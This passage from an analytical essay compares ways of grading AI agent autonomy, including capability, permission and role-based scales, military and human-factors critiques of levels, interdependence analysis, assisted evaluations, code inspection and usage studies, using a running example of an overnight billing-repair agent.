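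Reversibility doesn't clearly belong to either scale. Zheng and colleagues include it in their permission levels. Actions at A3 need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard, while actions at A4 may be irreversible. Safin and Balta instead treat approving an action and undoing it as separate matters. They pair autonomy with a five-level scale for agency, which is how much an agent can do with its tools, and count reversibility as part of agency.

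Like the user's role, permission can rank two agents in the wrong order of risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) compares a fully autonomous agent that can only read information with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The autonomous agent is safer, judged by the actions available to each, though access to sensitive data could change that. An ExxonMobil-style record would still show the safer agent as having more permission.

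### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales, each running from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect an environment, combined with how much that environment matters. Slight influence in a simulation scores 1, and comprehensive control in the physical world scores 5.
- **Goal complexity** rises from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals it has to divide into many competing subgoals, and finally to goals it generates itself.
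- **Generality** is the range of tasks the agent can master, from one game to everything people do with their minds.

They apply the scales to four systems, ranging from a Go program to a self-driving car:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
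| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each scale to a different kind of rule. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and more efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is doing what people want. Rules for one industry may not be enough for a general agent, which can carry a problem from one area into another.

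The scores also depend on how the agent is deployed. The same model can have very different efficacy with different tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly. If the billing company takes away the agent's password for the live system, its efficacy falls but its generality stays the same. If the engineer goes home, only the agent's autonomy should rise.

The autonomy score might not rise, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted that scale from the levels for cars, but changed it to grade how many tasks the system can do. At level 1 the system can do a single automated task, at level 2 a range of tasks, and at level 3 most of them. Lassiter and Bent describe the scale as centred on the agent's task performance, and contrast it with scales based on the role of the user or the agent.

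That description is fair but incomplete, because most of the levels also give the human a duty. At level 2, for example, the human has to stay engaged and be ready to take control. The billing agent can do most of the work alone, which suggests level 3 or 4, but in the daytime it works under direct oversight, which suggests level 1. The autonomy scale combines the two things that Zheng and colleagues want to separate. Splitting it into what the agent can do alone and what it is allowed to do alone would solve this, but would add a fifth score.

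Efficacy is also hard to score for software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which an agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent that charges credit cards directly fits none of these well, because it takes real money without handling physical objects or acting through a person.

### Twelve scores and a yes or no

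A manager deciding whether the billing agent may deploy tonight needs a way to combine the four numbers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer no general formula, but they do give one rule that uses several dimensions. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people want.

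The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which is unrelated to Eide and Holt's proposal, does have a formula. It combines the five user roles with twelve risk scores from 1 to 3, for factors such as how far harm could spread, how sensitive the data is and whether people can undo the agent's actions. A level 5 user role or a single score of 3 puts the agent in the top tier. Otherwise, at least one score of 2 puts it in the middle tier. The framework also sets an average score of 1.5 as a threshold for the middle tier, but this never changes the result, because an agent with that average must have at least one score of 2 or more and so is already above the lowest tier.

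Using the highest score is meant to keep many low scores from hiding one serious danger. This works well for an advisory system that handles medical records. In the framework's example, its average is only 1.42, but its score of 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the top tier. The drawback is that a low score on one dimension can't offset a high score on another, even when it does reduce the danger. Of the seven typical agents in the TrustX framework, four are in the top tier and none are in the lowest. Even a tool that only suggests code is in the middle tier, although a separate guide in the same framework gives the lowest as its expected tier.

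More scores also give assessors more chances to make mistakes. One of the seven examples is an agent that carries out purchases and payments. It gets a 1 for authority to act, although under the scoring guide a 1 is for agents that only read or advise, and a 3 is for those with full authority to execute transactions. With a 3, it would move from the middle tier to the top. Subjective scoring is an acknowledged limitation of the framework.

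Under the framework, coding agents with access to live systems are expected to be in the top tier, so the billing agent would be there both day and night. The tier is useful for deciding which agents need outside validation and continuous monitoring, but because it stays the same, it doesn't help in deciding whether the engineer can go home.

ExxonMobil's procedure produces a yes or no only because assessors must directly answer whether the risk is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues leave that judgement to the company's existing risk assessment. Assessors use the two grades to narrow the options and record the outcome, but they do most of the difficult reasoning in the questionnaire.

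Separate scores are more useful to the manager when the answer is no. If the agent often misdiagnoses billing faults, the company needs a better model or an easier task. If nobody could undo a bad deployment, a better model would help less than an automatic way to restore the old code and return the money. If the agent is good enough but nobody is awake to handle an emergency, the company can pay someone to be on call or wait until morning.

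## The case for dropping levels

A company can grade its agent on one scale or twelve and still not know what its engineer should look at before a deployment or how the engineer could correct a bad one. Some researchers in robotics and human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think the grading is part of the problem. They want designers to drop levels and work out how the person and the machine depend on each other.

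### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon autonomy levels. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of the levels. It thought the military used too little automation, partly because talk of ever higher levels made commanders fear machines that nobody controlled.

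The board's main objection was that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. Planners had turned popular versions of Sheridan's levels into roadmaps, with the functions needed for each level as milestones. For example, a program might reach its next milestone when a drone can follow a route alone. If nobody builds a display that warns the operator when the route becomes unsafe, someone still has to watch the video for the whole flight. The board found that extra staff were filling such gaps.

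It also objected to giving a vehicle one level for an entire mission. A drone may steer itself while a person decides where to point the camera, so it is at two levels at once. This is a complaint about misuse, as the board largely accepts. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing an interaction at a given moment, and designers can meet the objection by grading each function separately, as in the four-stage model. The main objection is harder to meet, because a designer who has graded all four stages still doesn't know what the operator needs to see.

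Another complaint was that levels suggest a ranking of machine intelligence, with each level harder to build than the last. The script that restarts the billing server is a good counterexample, because it would be near the top but took an engineer very little work to write.

The task force drew on briefings and on the military's experience in recent wars, but it did not compare programs that used levels with programs that didn't. It also reported that the military had rushed many systems into combat without enough training or support, which could have caused some of the same failures. Its claim that levels lead to brittle designs therefore rests on well-informed expert judgement.

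### Three views of the same system

In place of levels, the board proposed looking at every design from three sides.

The *cognitive echelon view* covers who uses the automation, from the pilot and sensor operator through the team leader to the mission commander. Each has different tasks, such as steering a vehicle, replanning a mission or judging the whole situation, and designers can assign each task to a person, a computer or both. In the billing company, the engineer checks the repair, a team leader decides which fault to fix first, and a manager may have to decide whether to suspend billing altogether, so an agent that helps the engineer may be no help to the manager.

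The *mission timeline view* covers the whole job, because roles change along the way. The board found that most effort had gone into the routine middle of a mission, such as flying a planned route, and much less into preparing, adapting and finishing. For the billing agent, the neglected parts would be agreeing on limits before the work starts, noticing when the original diagnosis no longer fits, and watching the live system after deployment.

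The *trade space view* lists five balances that more automation can upset. The last column applies each to the billing agent.

| Balance | Possible gain | Possible cost | In the billing repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness: best performance or resilience | Precise results in familiar situations | Brittleness | The fix handles a slow bank but fails when the bank is offline |
| Plans: efficiency or thoroughness | Less computing | Staying with the wrong plan | The agent keeps blaming the bank after the logs point elsewhere |
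| Impact: central or distributed action | Decisions at the right level of command | Expensive coordination | Three agents change related code, and engineers have to reconcile it |
| Perspectives: local or global view | A good match of detail to area covered | Too much data, slower decisions | The agent's activity log is too long to read |
| Responsibility: short-term or long-term goals | Trust | Breakdown in collaboration | A quick patch stops the charges but makes the next repair harder |

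The board's examples came mostly from drones. The Predator collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on the ground. As commanders asked for far more coverage than designers had planned for, it became common for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. Assigning the aircraft a level of autonomy would not have revealed either problem. The task force chairs' briefing on the findings, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), also lists gaps between responsibility and authority among the consequences of such systems.

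The three views help find problems but don't show which design is better. The billing company can't work out from the table above how much brittleness to accept for a faster repair. The board itself called the framework a starting point for others to refine.

### Designing for interdependence

In *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2017), Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich offer a more practical replacement for levels. They object that a level describes a single decision, while real work consists of many connected ones. They also argue that a level shows what the machine takes over but little about the work left to the human, and that it doesn't guide design, because a team that has chosen a level still doesn't know what to build.

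The billing company would soon run into the third problem. If it chooses level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent must wait for the engineer's approval before deploying. An "approve" button meets that requirement even if the engineer cannot see the code or the test results.

(The critics are a fairly close group. David Woods, a member of the Defense Science Board's task force, joined Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues in writing *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, an article that the board's findings prompted. Their agreement therefore counts for less than it would if separate groups had reached it independently.)

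Their alternative is interdependence analysis. Designers break a job into steps and list the abilities each step requires. For every step, they ask who could do it, who could help, and whether that help is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable. They then design the machine so that the help is possible, which involves three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the work.
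- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

One example is a walking robot that has to place its feet on uneven ground. A designer using levels of autonomy would ask whether the operator or the robot chooses the footsteps. But the two are good at different parts of the choice. The robot's software can quickly work out a series of steps that keeps it balanced, while the operator may recognize that one of those steps would land on something unstable. So the robot shows its planned footsteps before it moves, and the operator can adjust one and leave the rest alone.

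Displaying the planned footsteps makes the plan observable and the robot's next movements predictable, and letting the operator adjust them makes the robot directable. It is hard to say who chose the footsteps, but that hardly matters for the design. A robot that only let the operator accept or reject the whole path could easily be assigned the same level, but the operator would have to reject nine good steps to remove one bad one.

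The same analysis of the billing agent's deployment step might produce this:

| Requirement | What the engineer needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The exact change, which tests it passed, what nobody tested, and the current rate of wrong charges | Whether the engineer is available and has read the message |
| Predictability | When deployment will start, how many customers it will affect first, and what would make the agent restore the old code | How soon an answer will come, and which decisions the engineer wants to make |
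| Directability | Ways to pause, limit the fix to a few customers, change the remedy or restore the old code | A way to get a question answered, such as whether the bank has confirmed a payment |

The right-hand column is easy to forget, but an agent needs to be able to tell whether its engineer is asleep to choose sensibly between waiting and calling someone else.

The company could now build a system in which the agent deploys to 1% of customers, compares their charges with the bank's records and waits ten minutes before continuing. The engineer could stop the deployment at any point, which would restore the old code on every server. With these features, an engineer who approves nothing in advance could have more influence over the result than one who clicks through forty approvals.

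Somebody has to repeat the analysis for each kind of work the agent takes on, such as refunds or database changes. It is also only as good as its list of steps, so if nobody thinks of the bank being offline, the table will have no row for it.

### High automation with high control

That the engineer could gain influence while the agent does more is the main idea of Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Shneiderman blames Sheridan and Verplank's list for the belief that more automation must mean less human control, and finds the same assumption in the levels for cars. He puts automation and human control on separate axes instead:

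| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Robots that help surgeons cut more precisely |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman usually prefers the top right, especially for complex and poorly understood work. The bottom right suits tasks that leave no time for a person to intervene, provided that designers test extensively and monitor the device in use. Designers can go too far with either automation or human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that its designers left out of the manual, so pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which is why an aircraft's reverse thrusters work only after a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

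These axes differ from ExxonMobil's capability and permission. Permission is what the agent may do without asking, while Shneiderman's control is what a person can make happen. The billing company could increase both permission and control by letting the agent deploy without asking and giving the engineer a good way to stop it.

The argument is weaker once the engineer goes to bed. A display gives a sleeping person no control, and setting limits in the evening is a weaker kind of control than correcting the agent at midnight. Shneiderman has shown that designers can often avoid trading human control for automation, but the trade-off remains whenever the benefit of automation is that nobody has to be there.

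Shneiderman also disagrees with the other critics about what should replace levels. Johnson and colleagues think of people and machines as partners in joint work, while Shneiderman argues that computers should support human activity without counting as teammates. In practice, both would probably give the billing engineer the same stop button.

David Kaber, who created a ten-level scale with Mica Endsley in 1999, objects to treating autonomy as simply a high degree of automation. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes his three conditions for autonomy: viability, independence and self-governance. Roughly, a system is viable if it can keep functioning in its surroundings, independent if it doesn't need people's help, and self-governing if it determines how to do its work. Kaber applies these conditions by examining the demands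 a system makes on its environment, its human collaborators and the rules for its task.

This definition of autonomy requires more than operating without human involvement. The restart script is independent, but it works only in the setting an engineer prepared for it, and it governs nothing. On Kaber's account it is automation, even if it runs unattended for months. The overnight billing agent is closer to autonomy because it works out its own method, although it still needs people to supply logs, tests and passwords. Automating the script further would not make it as autonomous as the agent, so a single ladder from automation to autonomy is misleading.

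### Replies from the people who built the levels

Sheridan concedes a good deal to the critics of levels. Shneiderman quotes a remark from 2000 in which Sheridan was surprised that people had taken the published levels so seriously. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote a 2018 comment in which he wrote that he had never meant the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He also gave the levels that the US road safety agency adopted for cars as an example of levels that don't suit their context. These concessions still leave levels as a way of describing systems, which is all he had wanted from them.

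His comment was part of a debate in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which Kaber opened. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber listed criticisms of levels, including that they don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and don't address the right design question. Kaber proposed improving levels by adding detailed descriptions of how people respond to each one.

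Endsley also kept levels but gave them a smaller role. Kaber (2019), summarising the debate in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, says she thought levels were useful but that designers needed a model covering more factors. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats the level as one of several choices, along with which functions to automate and when. She wants the wider model because adding automation, and making it more reliable, leaves the people overseeing it less likely to be ready to take over. Designers therefore can't assume that people will stay as ready when the level is raised.

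The strongest defence of levels is Wickens (2017), *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, which argues that a simplified or elaborated version of the model can answer some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens predicts how people will perform from a system's degree of automation, which combines its levels and stages. In slides for the National Academies, he compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, because a higher degree of automation helps people more while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails.

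This prediction is useful to the billing company. Letting the agent work overnight should get repairs done faster and with less effort, but when the agent is wrong, the engineer will understand less of what happened and recover more slowly. A manager who knows this can budget for an on-call engineer before anyone has designed a screen. An interdependence table would take much longer to produce and would not give a general forecast.

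Researchers dispute whether the prediction holds outside the laboratory. Wickens and several co-authors found the pattern when they pooled 18 studies. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of those studies included anyone but students, and that those four, together with their own study of nuclear plant operators, gave little support to the prediction. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study was not a fair test, because a valve in the plant had failed, not the automation. But they accepted that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Repairing a live billing system is more like running a plant than doing a student's laboratory task,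 so the company should treat the prediction only as a reasonable warning.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe professionals' attempts to use levels. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of automation levels for pilots, but dropped them after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that form no simple order. The airlines instead let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect whose technical group had studied levels over several meetings asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did.

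These cases are anecdotes, but Jamieson and Skraaning take them as a sign that levels may not stay in use beyond conceptual design. Kaber disagrees. He recommends simple levels for the early concept phase, when a team is sketching who might do what. For detailed design, he recommends using Johnson and colleagues' interdependence analysis alongside levels with fuller descriptions of the likely results. He also recommends interdependence analysis for testing.

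### Do the objections apply to capability?

Most of these critics were attacking role-based levels, but some of their objections are more damaging to capability-based levels, which deliberately leave out the human. Role-based levels can include the human's part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the controls a user must have at each level, which partly answers the complaint that levels don't guide design.

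The objection to a single grade for a whole mission also carries over, since the billing agent's skill with code is weak evidence of its judgement on refunds. The objection to discrete steps of intelligence applies to the AGI levels and to ExxonMobil's C1 to C5, but not to METR's time horizon, which is continuous.

The warning about roadmaps is perhaps the most relevant today. Developers who aim for a longer time horizon have a reason to build agents that finish long jobs alone. METR scores only whether the agent completed the task, not whether people could observe or direct it. A developer guided by this measure could produce the kind of system the Defense Science Board complained about, impressive by itself but hard to work with.

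But the objections don't address the main purpose of capability thresholds, which is to judge what an agent could do if its safeguards failed or a criminal took it over. Analyzing how the agent works with the engineer can't show that.

### An interdependence table for regulators

Canellas and Haga argue that levels serve regulators badly too. At level 2 for cars, the driver must supervise the system, decide when it is appropriate to use it, and take over immediately when necessary. They call this division of tasks leftover allocation, because engineers automate what they can and people get the rest, whether or not those tasks make sense together. They compare it to a two-person team in which only one member has the instructions. The other must finish the job without warning if the first fails, and will take all the blame.

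The regulator learns from "level 2" only that the driver must notice when the system has misread the road. With an interdependence table, it could also ask the carmaker how the driver can see the mistake, and an empty cell would be a reason to refuse approval.

A regulator would still have trouble basing a whole system of rules on such tables. Two companies could divide the same job into different steps, and each has an incentive to leave out the rows where its product does badly. The tables have no natural order, so the regulator can't require extra safeguards above a certain point. Deciding which companies must file a table also requires a simpler test, such as a capability threshold or a list of risky uses.

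A more workable rule would require the analysis only for a short list of consequential actions, such as moving money, deleting records or changing live systems. The regulator could then check the answers by experiment. If the billing company claims that its engineer can halt a deployment, an inspector can start one on a test copy of the system, tell the engineer to stop it when half the servers have the new code, and time how long it takes to return them all to the old code.

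## What a test of autonomy measures

Checking whether an agent works at level 3 is harder than checking whether an engineer can halt a deployment, because people disagree about what a test of autonomy should measure. Two agents with the same controls should get the same level if autonomy is a design decision, but the one that is better at its job should get a higher level if autonomy is a kind of capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as a design decision, but the results of its proposed test look more like measures of capability.

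### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues call their test an assisted evaluation. Unlike in an ordinary capability benchmark, a standby user is available, and the testers look for the least help with which the agent reaches a pass mark. The standby user can be a person or another AI agent. The procedure has three steps:

1. The testers run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
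2. If it falls short, they run the tasks again, and the user now gives the kind of help an approver gives at level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice, as a consultant does at level 3. Each further round adds more involvement.
3. Once the agent passes, the testers read the user's log of the help given and match it to a level.

Testing a level 1 agent takes five rounds, which is expensive. Testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

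In an invented example with a pass mark of 80%, two versions of the billing agent use different models but the same approval prompt, so neither may deploy a fix until an engineer clicks "yes". The testers switch the prompt off for the round without help.

| Help from the user | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% |
| Approvals and rejections | 70% | Not needed |
| Advice as well | 85% | Not needed |
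| Level assigned | 3 | 5 |

The developer made the same design decision for both agents, roughly a level 4 one, but the test puts one agent below that level and the other above it. The agents differ only in how much help they need to do the job well, and needing less help to get the same result is a kind of capability. Feng and colleagues come close to saying so when they describe the round without help as an evaluation of the agent's "fully autonomous capabilities".

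They could reply that the testers should have left the approval prompt on. With nobody there to click "yes", both agents would stop before deploying and score zero in the round without help. The stronger agent would then pass once the user gave approvals, which puts it at level 4, as its developer intended. But the weaker agent would still need advice and would still be at level 3. With the prompt on, the result is the lower of two levels:

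measured level = min(level the controls allow, level at which the agent can pass)

For the stronger agent this is min(4, 5) = 4, and for the weaker one min(4, 3) = 3. A regulator who sees only the result can't tell whether the controls or the agent's limitations determined it. Feng and colleagues don't specify how testers should handle an agent's own prompts, although the stronger agent's level depends on that choice.

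The paper is also ambiguous about what an evaluation should measure. It gives the aim as the involvement an agent *requests*, but its procedure finds the involvement the agent *needs*. These can differ. The stronger agent requests approval for deployments it would usually get right without it, and the weaker agent requests only approval, though it would do much better with advice.

A level 3 result doesn't show that the weaker agent will consult anyone. If an engineer turned off the approval prompt, the agent would deploy by itself and fail 40% of the time. So an autonomy certificate needs evidence that the agent stops when it should, which requires a different kind of test. *DelegationBench* (2026), for example, uses 156 scenarios in which the right response may be to act, ask, request or refuse.

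### What else changes the level

An agent's level depends heavily on the pass mark. At 60%, the weaker agent would be at level 5 and nobody would have to supervise it, but at 70% it would be at level 4. At 90%, even the stronger agent would fall below level 5. Two certifying bodies with different pass marks could therefore assign different levels to every agent they test, even if neither made a mistake.

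The choice of tasks also affects which levels a test can detect. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, excludes any scenario that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically without a person. This makes sense for studying teamwork, because the person would make no difference in those scenarios. But an assisted evaluation that used only the remaining scenarios would leave out the tasks on which an agent could earn level 5.

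Some tasks require a person only because the person knows something the agent doesn't. Even a good billing agent can't guess a password or determine whether the company would rather refund customers at once. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a five-point autonomy score that doesn't penalize an agent for essential questions, such as asking for a value only the user knows, but does penalize it if the user has to redirect it or rerun its work. Assisted evaluation would benefit from the same distinction. However, an agent also scores low on the index if it fails to finish, so a low score can reflect either a need for correction or an incomplete task.

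The standby user's skill also affects the result. An engineer who knows the payment system gives better advice than one who joined last week, so the same agent may pass with one and fail with the other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that the effect could be large. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. (Verified success means that a model judged the session successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.) The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work, but Anthropic observed these users rather than assigning them to sessions, so some of the gap may have other causes. If an AI agent plays the standby user, the result depends partly on that agent's skill.

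*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* uses a similar method and openly calls the result a capability boundary. It measures a task's complexity, k, by counting the task's smallest meaningful steps. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate at that complexity and H is the target rate, then:

autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

This measure gives the agent no help and makes the tasks harder, while assisted evaluation keeps the tasks the same and adds help. Both find the point at which an agent becomes good enough, so it would be odd to call one result a capability and the other a design decision.

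The same mixture appears in research on ordinary use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, includes a question about how much agency and control the human has, but several of the possible answers describe whether the AI needs the human. One is that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". That answer doesn't fit a careful engineer who keeps control of a job the agent could have done alone, and none of the others fits very well.

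Assisted evaluation is still useful. If the billing company knew that approvals raise the weaker agent's success rate from 60% to 70% and that advice raises it to 85%, it could decide whether to pay for an engineer who can give advice. Those three percentages are more useful than the level that replaces them, and "need for help" would be a more accurate name than "autonomy" for what they measure.

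### Reading the code instead

Reading the program is a more direct way to find out what a developer decided. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They looked for particular settings in the code and rated each application lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher |
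|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Only conversation | Can run any code | 8 of 10 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end | 3 of 10 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | None |

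Nobody has to run the agent, so the method is cheap and the agent can't do any damage during the test. It also detects the design decision that assisted evaluation obscures. An inspector reading the code of the two billing agents would find the same approval prompt in both and give them the same rating for human involvement. By Feng and colleagues' own definition of autonomy, this is the right answer, although they consider code inspection suitable only as a preliminary step. (Actions and environment are closer to what they call agency.)

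Their objection is that code doesn't show how the user and the agent interact, and Cihon and colleagues largely agree. Inspecting code can't show what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation or how it adjusts to a user's replies. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. A setting that records only whether the user gives approval doesn't distinguish between the two.

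Even a clear setting can give the wrong idea of how autonomous an application is. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" asks the user for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An agent that waits for permission and one that proceeds when nobody answers can therefore have the same setting, although Sheridan and Verplank put these arrangements at different levels. An application may also have one agent that consults the user and several others that never do, as two of the ten applications did.

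For a product such as Claude Code, an inspector would also need the billing company's settings, including its engineers' rules about which commands to allow. Some of the control is in the model itself rather than in any settings file, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. An inspector could read all the surrounding code and still not know how often the agent will stop to ask.

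### A record of what users allow

If neither the code nor a benchmark shows how much people will be involved, researchers can observe people using the agents. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 study. For Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. For agents that other companies build on its models, it saw only individual tool calls, which it couldn't link into sessions.

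The longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is reasonable evidence that capability isn't the only cause of autonomy. But the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and smooth growth doesn't rule out a large delayed effect of new models. People may need weeks to learn what a model can do, and a seven-day average smooths the curve further.

Turn length is also an awkward measure of autonomy. The same work takes a shorter turn if the model is faster or the agent splits the job among several helpers. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain the slight fall in the figure after mid-January. Turn lengths also aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, such as the nearly five hours it gave Claude Opus 4.5, because time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks.

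Experienced users chose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users of the same product. They also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Users therefore appear to become less involved with experience if involvement is measured by approvals, but more involved if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each action beforehand and instead step in when something goes wrong.

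That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Their turns may also be longer when they don't have to approve each step, which gives them more time to interrupt. People who dislike supervising agents may stop using Claude Code before they become experienced.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and that features such as a planning mode may cause some of the questions.

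These findings support Anthropic's view that the model, the user and the product jointly determine an agent's autonomy. A test before release therefore can't fully predict the level of autonomy an agent will have in use. Autonomy still depends partly on capability, because people probably give an agent more freedom when it makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

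All of this evidence comes from one company's products, and mostly from software engineering, where people can easily test the result. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

### Later evidence on who decides

Anthropic's report on expertise, from June 2026, covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It counts decisions instead of measuring time. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out.

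The user is in charge of the plan, like an operator, but leaves most of the execution to the agent, as an observer would. The user's shares of planning and execution together describe this arrangement better than either role alone.

The agent's independence also varied with the user's knowledge. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. So an engineer who understands the billing system may get longer stretches of unsupervised work from the same agent than a colleague who doesn't. A model rated expertise from the same conversations, partly by how precise the instructions were, so the ratings aren't fully separate from the action counts. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and presumably includes many of the agents that nobody is watching.

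A survey from outside the company supports the same conclusion. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in different activities. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities. Some of that variation may exist because the developers used different agents, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative. Still, a level assigned before release probably can't predict behaviour that depends this much on the individual user.

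A company's written policy may also differ from what its staff do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the policy states. It recommends collecting evidence such as how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. An assessor who found that the billing engineer approved every deployment within two seconds would have good reason to doubt the official level.

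### Whether raters agree

Regulators also need two inspectors who examine the same agent to give it the same level. Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is, because people who guess will agree some of the time. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two of the people who labelled scenarios for *DelegationBench* agreed in 78% of cases on whether the agent should act. Given how often each chose "act", chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.55. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that works for any number of raters.

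Several studies report such figures for judgements related to autonomy. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts rated how much human involvement work tasks require. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters sorted developers' written answers into five levels according to how much autonomy the developers would accept.

| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass!* | Developers' written answers | 0.93 |
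| Cihon and colleagues | The code of ten applications | 0.64 overall |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Human involvement in work tasks | 0.51 |
| *DelegationBench* | Whether to act, ask, request or refuse | 0.44 |

Agreement was highest for interpreting sentences, and someone who writes that an agent must always ask first has nearly stated the level. Agreement was much lower when people judged what an agent should do. This is a problem for any test of whether an agent asks at the right time, because the test needs an answer key and the people writing it disagree. Agreement on the key was somewhat higher, at 0.54, when people chose only between acting and not acting.

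Only Cihon and colleagues had people rate actual agents. Agreement among their three raters, measured by kappa, was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions. This gap is weak evidence that roles are easier to grade than powers, because there were only ten applications and the raters ended up placing eight of them in the same category for actions. When nearly everything belongs in one category, a few disagreements are enough to produce a low kappa.

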